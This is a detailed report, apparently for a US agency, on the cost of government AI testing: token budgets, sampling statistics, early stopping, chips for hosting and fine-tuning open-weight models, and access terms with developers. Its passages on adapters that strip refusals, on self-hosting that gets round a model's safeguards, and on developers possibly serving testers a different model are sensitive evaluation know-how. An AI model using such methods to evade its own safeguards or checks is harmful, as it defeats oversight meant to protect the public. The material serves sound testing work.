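Public benchmarks of software engineering and office-style research are at the lower end of the cost range. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) collected the cost of one pass on five of them for three frontier models. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real software faults, cost $715 to $935, or less than $2 per task. Costs differed much more between models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $297, GPT-5.5 cost $122 and the Claude model cost $1,305, so an agency cannot safely use one model's cost to estimate another's.

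The hacking tasks in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, are closer to what CAISSI would run. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tasks with a limit of 1,000 turns, paid under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, though a few cost close to $100.

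At the worked case's average price, a run that used all 50 million tokens would cost $86, so the worked case looks expensive beside UK AISI's figures. One likely reason is that many runs finish early, while the formula assumes every attempt uses its full allowance. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, between 0% and 35% of runs used up their budget, depending on the benchmark and on whether the model was told if its answers were right. Most of the others stopped because the model had succeeded or kept repeating an answer. The study did not report these shares for hacking tasks, where runs may last longer.

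An agency can estimate its likely spending from the average number of tokens used in a pilot, and calculate the most it could owe from the full token allowance.

UK AISI's hardest published test in this group is The Last Ones, a practice corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute doesn't give a cost in dollars, but the test has the same token limit as the worked case's long tier, where 10 full attempts would cost about $1,700.

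The most expensive published example here is a mathematics benchmark of 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026, for which models must write proofs that a program can check (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave each model one attempt per conjecture and stopped each attempt after $300 or 72 hours of working time. It calculated spending at the model developers' standard prices (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). One pass through the benchmark cost roughly $20,000.

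GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Those solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have prevented all three. Epoch spent over $220,000 on all of Astra's attempts, an average of more than $1,100 each. Nearly 90% of the attempts were on conjectures it never solved.

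| Test | Limit per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Five software and research benchmarks, from Shi and colleagues | Varies | $0.74 to $12.48 on average |
| UK AISI's hacking tasks | 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Irregular's hacking tasks | 1,000 turns | Under $1 to nearly $100 |
| Erdős conjectures, standard run | $300 or 72 hours | About $300 |
| Erdős conjectures, all attempts by Astra | Often above $300 | Over $1,100 on average |
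| Worked case, long tier | 100 million tokens | $172 if the model uses them all |

Many test reports still omit these costs. Bragg and colleagues reviewed collections of agent tests in 2025 and named the Holistic Agent Leaderboard as one of the few that measured cost. They consider leaving out cost a serious gap, since an agent can score higher simply by running several times and taking a majority vote. An agency that compares two models should therefore check that both were tested with similar budgets.

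### How success rises with the token budget

UK AISI's hacking results suggest that a low token limit can hide a good part of what a model can do. On its tasks, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 5 million to 10 million tokens helps about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million, which costs ten times as much. With the same set of models, about 8% of the tasks were solvable only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million.

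AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take, with a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes a model five to ten times as many tokens. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week of work takes billions. These round figures rise faster than the exponent implies and are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

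A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and for a government tester those are often the most worrying. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. When the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, UK AISI's estimate of the length of hacking task that the best current models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. The limit also affects how fast models appear to be improving, since the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

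More tokens do not improve results on every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on seven benchmarks with much larger token limits than testers usually allow. They counted a curve of success against tokens as level if success was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when the run ended.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit tested | Average gain | State at the higher limit |
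|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Level for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | Still rising for all six |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Level for most |
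| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly still rising for newer models |
| UK AISI's hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | Still rising for all ten |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | Still rising for three of five |

The gains on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the test had only 12 tasks. The pattern still makes sense, because extra tokens help most when a model can check its work, for instance by running code or trying a password, and HealthBench gave models few ways to do that. An agency should probably give its largest token budgets to hacking and autonomy tests and keep conversational tests short.

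A model's score can also stop rising with more tokens for different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, apparently because it could get no further, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. An agency can stop adding tokens in both cases, but only Mythos Preview is dangerous.

Test results depend on the rules of the test as well as the budget. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half the runs, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised success by 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because a real attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. But someone following a model's advice on a pathogen may not learn whether it worked for weeks, so a biological test that gave the model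 immediate feedback could overstate the danger.

The agency must also decide whether to spend a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 42% of the time on average, while ten attempts sharing the same budget produced at least one success 61% of the time. Splitting the budget added only 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench, and it helped only near the largest budgets. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts. The study did not include hacking tasks, but they resemble the last three benchmarks because later steps in an attempt build on earlier ones. For hacking tasks, an agency should make sure each attempt is long enough before paying for more.

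### The cost of certainty

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, an observed success rate of 30%, but the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. At 11%, an attacker would have to pay for about nine attempts on average to succeed once, while at 60% the attacker would usually succeed by the second attempt.

Comparing models takes even more runs. To tell a 30% success rate from a 60% rate, an agency needs about 42 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. At $172 per run, that costs about $7,200 per model for a single task. Telling 30% from 40% takes about 356 runs of each model, or about $61,000 per model.

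The agency also needs to repeat tests that the model fails. If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the 95% interval for its success rate still extends up to 28%. Bringing the upper end down to 5% would take 73 failures in a row, at a cost of about $12,600. A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that the model would also fail for an attacker who can try a hundred times.

The average score over many tasks is more precise than the result for any one of them. With 10 attempts at each of 50 tasks, random variation between attempts adds a standard error of at most about 2.2 percentage points to the average. But the tasks are also only a sample of what an attacker might try. If success rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 5.7 points, which repeating the same tasks does not reduce. To measure general ability,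 an agency would do better to write more tasks than to increase the attempts per task from 10 to 40.

Long tasks are hard to build, and even large testers have few of them. UK AISI's estimates of how fast hacking ability is growing relied on only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. The 50 long tasks in the worked case would be an ambitious collection.

Many published tests give a model only one attempt per task. *Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 models on 145 tasks in three-dimensional design, with one scored submission per model on each of the 15 tasks that involved building an interactive world. This is reasonable for ranking models by their average scores. A government tester more often needs to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, which requires paying for repeated attempts. It could make 10 attempts at every task and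 reserve 42 or more for the few tasks whose results would change its advice.

### Falling prices and growing bills

Running the best AI models on benchmarks has become more expensive even though token prices have generally fallen, so an agency may not save money by waiting to test them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined price records with results on science questions, mathematics problems and software tasks from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, but the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year because they were larger and wrote much more before answering.

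The cost of testing frontier models mostly follows the second trend, because a tester has to test each new model rather than last year's abilities at this year's prices. At the lowest of these growth rates, the $4.1 million plan would cost about $12 million the following year, and at the highest it would cost about $74 million.

Those projections are probably too steep for a plan with fixed token limits. If an agency keeps the same tasks and limits, its bill can rise only if the price per token does. But models would eventually solve all the old tasks, and the agency would need longer ones with higher limits. Raising the worked case's long tier from 100 million tokens to 1 billion would increase its cost from $86,000 to $861,000 per pass. The projections also rest on limited data, which end in November 2025 and include only 21 price points from the software benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues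 looked at all the models in their data, rather than just the best, they found that benchmark costs had stayed flat or risen.

An agency would be unwise to assume in its budget that prices will fall. It could plan each year's token limits separately, price them at current rates and keep a reserve for models that cost more than expected.

Falling prices also affect how much an agency should spend on a single attempt. If a successful attack costs $1,400 in tokens this year, a 5- to 10-fold price drop would cut that to $140 to $280 next year. A test limited to what a typical criminal would pay today could be out of date while the model is still in use. The agency can learn more by testing at several budgets, including some well above what most attackers can afford.

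### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to cut costs is to stop runs that are not making progress. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a second model judged that at least three answers in a row were essentially the same. This method requires no past data, but the judging model may be stricter on some kinds of task than on others.

Shi and colleagues went further and tried to predict the result of a run before it finished. They trained two small statistical models on more than 21,000 completed runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The models' inputs included repeated commands, error messages and the time since the agent last edited a file. When either model's confidence was high enough, the software stopped the run and recorded the predicted result.

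On three benchmarks, this removed 13% to 26% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. Each agent's score changed by one or two percentage points on average. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut input tokens by 33% and output tokens by 29%. The same percentage cuts would save about $32,000 per pass in the worked case.

CAISSI might struggle to get the same results. The method learns from previous runs of the same test, and an agency with secret or newly written tasks may have very few. Predictions based on older models may also be wrong for newer ones. A long series of failed commands may have meant that an older model was stuck, whereas a newer one might recover after 40 million tokens. The software would stop that run early and record a failure. This error barely affects a ranking of 16 agents, but it could make a government tester miss the only successful attack. The agency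 could use early stopping for routine comparisons and let some runs on its most important tasks continue to the end.

An agency can also choose the token limit by cost per success, as Irregular has proposed. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A success is expensive if the limit is so low that almost every attempt fails, or so high that the agency pays for long runs that would fail anyway. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time with 10 million tokens, 30% with 50 million and 33% with 100 million. If every attempt uses its full allowance at the worked case's prices, a success costs about $344 with the 10 million limit, $287 with 50 million and $522 with 100 million.

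AISI suggests looking for the lowest point on this curve, which here is at 50 million tokens. This is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost a criminal on a limited budget. It is less suitable for finding the most a model can do, because a hostile state might be willing to pay $522. The method also cannot show whether another 50 million tokens would have been enough to solve a task that no model has solved, because such a task has no cost per success.

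Testing in stages lets an agency vary the number of tokens it uses on each run. UK AISI reports that on The Last Ones, it ran three of the models 15 times each, up to 10 million tokens per run, and continued only five of each model's runs to 100 million. This limited the total to 600 million tokens per model instead of 1.5 billion. Mythos Preview, the strongest model, got the full 100 million tokens in each of its 10 runs.

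In the worked case, the agency could give each long task seven attempts at 10 million tokens and three at 100 million, which would cut the cost of the long tier from $86,000 to about $32,000. But if all three full-length attempts failed, the 95% interval for the model's success rate would still reach up to 56%, so the agency would need more long attempts on any task the model came close to completing.

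The agency also has to choose carefully which runs to continue. If it had dropped every model that failed to finish The Last Ones within 10 million tokens, it would have dropped all of them, including Mythos Preview. The number of steps completed would be a better guide, because a model that has reached step 15 and is still advancing is worth giving more tokens. The agency could still drop a model that would have suddenly succeeded after a long time without visible progress, so it should also continue a few randomly chosen runs to the full limit.

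UK AISI is trying to predict results at high token budgets from runs with smaller budgets. This could bring the largest savings, but AISI still lists it as an open question. An agency cannot tell from a smooth curve up to 10 million tokens whether the model will get stuck at 60 million, so if it relies on such a forecast, it should keep enough money and time to check it on the most important tasks.

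## Hardware for hosting and fine-tuning a model

An agency that hosts a model itself, instead of paying a developer per token, has to pay for enough chips to hold the whole model in memory, even to run a single query. Memory therefore usually sets the minimum size of the cluster.

Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because it is close in size to several other leading open-weight models. The French company Mistral first previewed it on its own service. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 29 October, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the licence allows further training, and only those who sell the model as a service need a separate agreement.

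### Fitting the weights into memory

A chip reads the model's weights from its own fast memory each time it produces a token. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes used to store each one. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, and its main version stores each one in a single byte, using the FP8 format, so the weights take about 1.05 terabytes. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the files on Hugging Face total 1.06 terabytes.

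The model uses only about 49 billion of these parameters for any one token. It is a mixture of experts with 128 specialised sub-networks, and each token passes through four of them plus a shared one that processes every token. This makes the model much faster than its size suggests, but it doesn't save memory. All the experts have to be loaded because the next token may need any of them.

A standard server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The total, 1,128 gigabytes, is barely enough to hold the weights. Digital Matters, citing the setup guide for vLLM, a program for running models on a server, puts the load at about 128 gibibytes (137 gigabytes) per chip. That leaves less than 4 gigabytes free on each chip, or about 29 on the whole server.

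The server needs that space for the KV cache, the stored results that save the model from processing the same text again at every step. The cache's size per token is the number of layers in the model times the numbers stored per layer times the bytes per number. A model with 60 layers that stores 1,000 two-byte numbers in each needs 120 kilobytes per token, so an agentic test that has reached 100,000 tokens needs 12 gigabytes. Eight H200s would have room for two such tests, but the worked case in the previous section needed about 50 attempts running at once.

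The vLLM guide therefore uses 16 H200s for this version of the model, which leaves more than a terabyte for the cache, enough for about 90 of these records. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips have 2.1 terabytes in total and can host the same version in one server. An agency should measure the cache for each model, because designs differ widely and a few attempts that run to Mistral Large 4's maximum of a million tokens would use as much memory as dozens of shorter ones.

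The same arithmetic gives the chip counts below for the other large open-weight models, whose sizes come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The third column shows the chips needed for the weights alone, and the last column shows those needed for full fine-tuning, at 16 bytes per parameter.

| Model | Parameters, total and active | H200s to hold the weights at one byte each | H200s for full fine-tuning |
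|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion, 18 billion | 3 | 37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion, 40 billion | 6 | 86 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion, 49 billion | 8 | 120 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | 12 | 182 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | 20 | 318 |

### Whether to test a compressed copy

An agency can use fewer chips by quantising the model, which means storing each weight less precisely. Mistral publishes a 610-gigabyte version of Large 4 that stores most weights in about half a byte each. Four B200 or B300 chips can run it, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. Independent developers have quantised the model further. The smallest version, at 233 gigabytes, should fit on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory, according to Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*.

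Compression can change the model's answers. Mistral reports that its half-size version loses no accuracy on the tests it lists. But for the previous model, vLLM's *Mistral Large 3* notes a minor drop on tests with images, probably because the developers had tuned the compression mainly on text. Unsloth says its smallest version of Large 4 retains 91% of the original's top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first choice of token. An agent chooses thousands of tokens in a long hacking attempt, so small differences could add up.

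Checking whether compression affects a model's scores takes more than a few runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four scientific tasks and found that about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. A tester who ran the original and the compressed copy five times each could easily mistake this noise for an effect of compression, or miss a real effect. Wiedmann and colleagues used one-byte versions of their models because their resources were limited.

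An agency measuring the most a model can do should run it at the precision in which the developer released it. The agency might also test a compressed copy of a dangerous model, since an attacker without a data centre would use one.

### Memory for full fine-tuning

Inference needs one copy of the weights. Training needs several other sets of numbers of the same length, which is why it takes so much more memory. A common recipe uses 16 bytes for each parameter:

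| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Working copy of the weight | 2 |
| Gradient (the direction in which the weight should change) | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight, so that tiny changes are not lost in rounding | 4 |
| Running average of past gradients | 4 |
| Running average of their squares, which sets the size of each change | 4 |

At 1.05 trillion parameters, this comes to 16.8 terabytes, or 120 H200s in 15 servers. The real cluster would have to be larger, because the chips also have to store activations until they have used them to calculate the gradients. Activations take up more memory as the length and number of the training examples increase. Eight B300 servers hold 16.8 terabytes, which would leave no room for activations.

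The calculations themselves may take very little time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to change the parameters. Suppose the agency has 1,000 worked answers of 5,000 tokens each and trains the model on them three times. The training would cover 15 million tokens and take about 4.4 billion billion operations. If each chip performs 300 trillion operations a second, the job takes about four chip-hours, or two minutes on 120 chips.

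An agency would therefore need 120 chips to hold the model during training, even though the training itself would take only minutes. Loading the weights, fixing errors and saving the result would take much longer. For this job alone, it would be more reasonable to rent the 15 servers for a day than to buy them.

### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use. The agency freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The adapter's output is added to that of the original weights.

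A large model consists mostly of grids of numbers, called weights. A grid with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 64 million weights. LoRA leaves that grid unchanged and trains two new ones, 8,000 by 16 and 16 by 8,000, which multiply together to make a correction the same size as the original. Because the new grids are so thin, they have only 256,000 weights in total, or 0.4% as many as the original.

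If the adapter for Mistral Large 4 had 0.5% as many parameters as the model, it would have about 5 billion. At 16 bytes each, these would take 84 gigabytes. The model's own parameters are frozen and need no gradients or averages, so they would still take 1.06 terabytes. The total of about 1.14 terabytes is slightly more than eight H200s hold, but 16 would have plenty of room for activations. An agency could therefore train an adapter on the same 16 chips that it uses to run the tests. Some training software works only with two-byte weights. The frozen model would then take 2.1 terabytes, and the agency should plan for 24 chips.

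Adapters also reduce the hardware or loading time needed after training. An agency that wants to fine-tune a model separately for 12 tests could keep one copy of the model in memory and switch between 12 adapters of about 10 gigabytes each. With 12 fully fine-tuned models, the agency would need a separate set of chips for each or have to load them one after another.

An adapter can make only a limited kind of change to a model. It will probably be enough to remove refusals or bring out an ability the model already has, because a model can learn these changes from very few examples. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden ability from a single example, though in much smaller models. But an agency that relies on an adapter might underestimate what a well-funded attacker could add to a model with months of training.

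### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the agency needs compute for inference as well as training. After each batch of attempts, the training software adjusts the weights and sends them to the chips that generate the next batch.

A modest run might have 100 rounds of 512 attempts, each 20,000 tokens long, or about a billion tokens in total. If a copy of the model on 16 chips generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its attempts, generating the billion tokens takes 28 hours, or about 455 chip-hours. Training on them takes about 280 more chip-hours at the speed assumed above, so inference uses more than half of the compute.

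Agentic tasks shift the balance further. A short hacking attempt in the worked case produced 250,000 tokens of output. Generating 51,200 such attempts would take 5,700 chip-hours, or 15 days with one copy of the model, even if the chips kept up the same speed. The chips may also sit idle while the model waits for a slow tool.

The cluster has to hold one copy of the model for generating attempts and another for training, unless the agency alternates between the two tasks on the same chips, which is slower. Some methods also compare the model with its original version to keep its output from becoming nonsense. If the agency is training an adapter, this comparison doesn't need a third copy, because the software can switch the adapter off to get the original model back.

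| Work on Mistral Large 4 | H200s |
|---|---|
| Holding the weights, with room for about two long records | 8 |
| Running about 90 long attempts at once | 16 |
| Training an adapter | 16 to 24 |
| Reinforcement learning with an adapter | 32 to 40 |
| Full fine-tuning | More than 120 |
| Full reinforcement learning | More than 136 |

Thirty-two chips are a sensible starting point for an agency that tests one open-weight model of this size at a time. The agency could run the agentic tests on 16 chips while training adapters on the other 16, then use all 32 for reinforcement learning.

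### How CAISSI has hosted open-weight models

The US government's tester has run downloaded weights on rented chips. In its first published evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, CAISSI (then CAISI) compared three of them with four American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the agency ran the weights locally instead of using the vendor's interface. Running weights locally can mean using either owned or rented chips.

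In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran the model on H200 and B200 chips in the cloud, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a set of hard science questions. Any agency that hosts a model should do the same, because a wrong setting can lower scores without causing an obvious error. CAISI did not report how many chips it used or what they cost. At one byte per parameter, a model of this size would not fit on a single H200 or B200 server.

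The agentic tests had a budget of 1 million "weighted" tokens per task for hacking and for a programming test called PortBench, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. Weighting presumably counts cheaper tokens, such as cached input, as less than a full token, so these budgets are not directly comparable with UK AISI's 50 million, but they still look small. V4 Pro solved 32% of the hacking tasks, a figure CAISI estimated from part of the set, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The comparison is reasonable because CAISI controlled the budgets across models. However, 32% may not be the most V4 Pro could do, since UK AISI found that success on its own hacking tasks kept rising with the token limit.

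CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam design, to combine results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models into one scale of ability. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and models the chance of success as a function of θ − δ alone. On this scale, a lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, which made GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

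According to DeepSeek's own results, its model performed as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's results differed partly because it used tests that were not public, including PortBench, which it had written. Hosting the model let CAISI use those tests without showing them to DeepSeek. It could not protect the tests this way when it evaluated the closed American models.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came five weeks after the model's release in November 2025. CAISI referred readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods, so it probably ran downloaded weights again, but it did not specify the chips or token budgets. Kimi solved 40% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, the same share as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi scored 56%, compared with 63% for GPT-5.

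These evaluations mostly measured the models as released. In a later assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, CAISI noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts. An agency whose cluster can only run a model therefore can't test some of what an attacker could do with it.

### What the hosted interface would cost

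CAISI probably did not rent chips to save money. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens, $0.07 for cached input and $2.10 for output. At those prices, one pass through the worked case's 60 billion tokens costs about $13,900, compared with $103,000 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Digital Matters calculates that a rented eight-chip server would have to generate about 17,000 tokens a second continuously to match Mistral's output price. This implies a rent of about $129 an hour, or $16 per chip. Two weeks at that rate would cost $43,000, three times as much as the pass through Mistral's service.

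For the extra $29,000, the agency keeps its questions private, chooses when the test runs and can fine-tune the model. Twelve adapter runs of eight hours each on 16 chips would cost about $25,000 at the same rental rate, and 12 full fine-tuning runs on 120 chips would cost about $184,000. It makes sense to use Mistral's service for public benchmarks and early trials of the test software, and to rent chips for secret questions and training.

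### The CAISI+ proposal

The most detailed public proposal for a US government testing cluster is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by a policy fellow. The proposal would expand CAISI into a body called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff and its own secure cluster. Setting up CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. The low end of the annual running cost is almost seven times the $10 million that CAISI had in mid-2025.

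The memo suggests that the cluster could be modest, at 128 to 512 state-of-the-art GPUs. It attributes this range to "other researchers", who "hypothesized" it for a proposed "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster". The memo gives no calculation to support the range, only a comparison with training clusters, such as the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B. A budget request should not rely heavily on the range until someone has worked out what the chips would do.

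The memory arithmetic gives it some support. A cluster of 128 H200s has 18 terabytes of memory, enough for eight copies of Mistral Large 4 with long records, or for one full fine-tuning run with little to spare. Fully fine-tuning Kimi K3 takes about 45 terabytes, which is too much for 128 H200s but would fit in the 72 terabytes that 512 provide. The closed models that CAISI+ would mainly exist to test may be larger still, and their developers don't publish the sizes. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need 80 terabytes for full fine-tuning, which would fit on 512 B300s but not on 512 H200s.

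The chips would be only a small part of the setup cost. Suppose each chip costs $60,000, including its share of the server and network.

| | 128 chips | 512 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at $60,000 each | $7.7 million | $30.7 million |
| Chips at $100,000 each | $12.8 million | $51.2 million |
| Setup cost in the memo | $155 million (low estimate) | $275 million (high estimate) |
| Share spent on chips | 5% to 8% | 11% to 19% |

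Even at the higher price, more than 80% of the money would go on other things, of which security and buildings are probably the largest. Under the memo's proposal, the core of the cluster would have no connection to outside networks and would meet Security Level 5, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against the most capable states. The memo cites the consultancy Gladstone AI's argument that no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough, so part of the money would pay for research into how to build a data centre that is.

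Electricity would be a minor expense. If each of 512 chips drew 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a year's power at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $900,000. A staff of 80 to 150, at $300,000 each with overheads, would cost $24 million to $45 million a year. By the memo's estimate, 25% to 35% of staff would work on security operations, which include both attacking and guarding models.

The security is necessary if developers are to hand over closed weights or if the tests involve nuclear secrets. It adds nothing to a test of Mistral Large 4 with unclassified questions, because anyone can download the weights. An agency could start by renting chips to test open-weight models, for perhaps 1% of the CAISI+ setup cost, and ask for the secure facility separately once developers have agreed to use it. The memo also recommends a phased approach, with less sensitive tests run on the Energy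 Department's machines.

The reason to start work on the secure facility early is how long it takes. Under the memo's timetable, procurement begins in the first six months, construction begins only after 12 to 18 months, and full capacity comes later. The memo's target of early 2027 is not achievable with CAISI's budget still at about $10 million to $15 million.

### Renting, reserving or buying

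An agency can rent chips by the hour, reserve them for a year or more at a lower rate, or buy them. The choice depends mostly on how many hours the agency will use them and how long they will remain useful.

If the agency tests six open-weight models a year and uses 32 chips for three weeks on each, the chips are busy for 126 days, or 35% of the year. Suppose each chip rents for $16 an hour, the figure implied by Digital Matters, or $6 an hour with a one-year reservation. Suppose buying costs $60,000 per chip, plus $10,000 a year for space, power and repairs. An engineer costs $250,000 a year, and the agency needs one if it rents and two if it owns. Apart from the $16 rate, these prices are assumptions, and the agency should replace them with quotes.

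| Arrangement | Chips | Engineers | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent by the hour for 126 days | $1.55 million | $0.25 million | $1.80 million |
| Reserve for the whole year | $1.68 million | $0.25 million | $1.93 million |
| Buy and replace after four years | $0.80 million | $0.50 million | $1.30 million |
| Buy and replace after two years | $1.28 million | $0.50 million | $1.78 million |

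Buying is cheapest if the chips last four years, but most of the advantage disappears if the agency has to replace them after two. If the agency tests only three models a year, renting by the hour would be the cheapest option, at about $1.02 million. With 12 models, renting by the hour would cost $3.35 million, and buying would be much cheaper. The second engineer adds about $7,800 per chip per year at this scale (32 chips), but would add less than $500 per chip in a 512-chip cluster.

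A server can quickly become too small for new models. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and, at one byte per parameter, runs on a single server of H200s, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. An agency that bought that server for Large 3 would have had more than 400 gigabytes of memory to spare. Less than a year later, the same server could barely load Large 4. The agency could still use it for smaller models and for grading, but would have to buy or rent a second server for the model it most wanted to test.

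Renting is also faster. A cloud company can provide chips within hours if it has any free, while a purchase has to go through federal procurement, delivery and installation, which can take many months. The agency's building may also not be ready to house the servers. Four eight-chip servers can draw more than 40 kilowatts and need enough cooling to match, and the Federation of American Scientists memo repeats reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling".

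Renting by the hour is riskier when a major model comes out, because other customers may want the same chips that week. A reservation guarantees the chips, but the agency also pays for months when they sit idle. CAISSI could reserve 16 chips for routine tests and grading, which would cost about $840,000 a year at $6 an hour, and rent more for training runs and new releases. Full fine-tuning on 120 rented chips would add about $46,000 a day, so the agency could do it a few times a year without owning nearly that many.

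## Testing on the developer's own servers

An agency can test open-weight models on rented chips, but closed models normally stay on their developers' servers. Testing them there saves the agency from buying hundreds of chips and gives the developer some control over every stage of the test, from the agreement to the report.

### From the agreement to the test run

Testing on the developer's own servers begins with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI has one with CAISI in the US and another with AISI in the UK, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), but its terms for private testers are better known. Private testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the contracts.

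The developer also decides how long the access lasts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before a release. One developer said more than three weeks and another said more than two. Some evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week. A developer could also shorten the access by releasing the model earlier than planned. If the agency in the worked case lost four of its 14 days, it would have to process 69,000 tokens a second instead of 50,000 to finish one pass.

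The developer opens an account for the tester. It has to know which account is the tester's so that its filters don't block questions about nerve agents. But the developer could then also answer the tester's requests with a more cautious model than its customers get. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this to a government tester.

The agency then asks for a particular version of the model, such as one with its safeguards off. It sees only the model's name, which the developer can attach to any set of weights. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, so the public may get a model with more training than the one tested, even if no one acts in bad faith. A more troubling case involved LMArena, a public site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. In April 2025, Meta gave the site a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation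 and differed from the one it released.

A developer could also delay a test by limiting how fast its servers run it, and the agency would struggle to tell a deliberate slowdown from one caused by heavy demand. The agreement could set a minimum speed and add a day of access for each day the service falls below it.

During the test, the agency depends on the developer's knowledge of its own model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in hacking tests when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves task-relevant information as the record grows. A tester who left it out would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance, and asks capability testers to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. The agency should follow this advice but also try its own scaffolds,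 because a developer that wants a low score has little reason to share its best methods.

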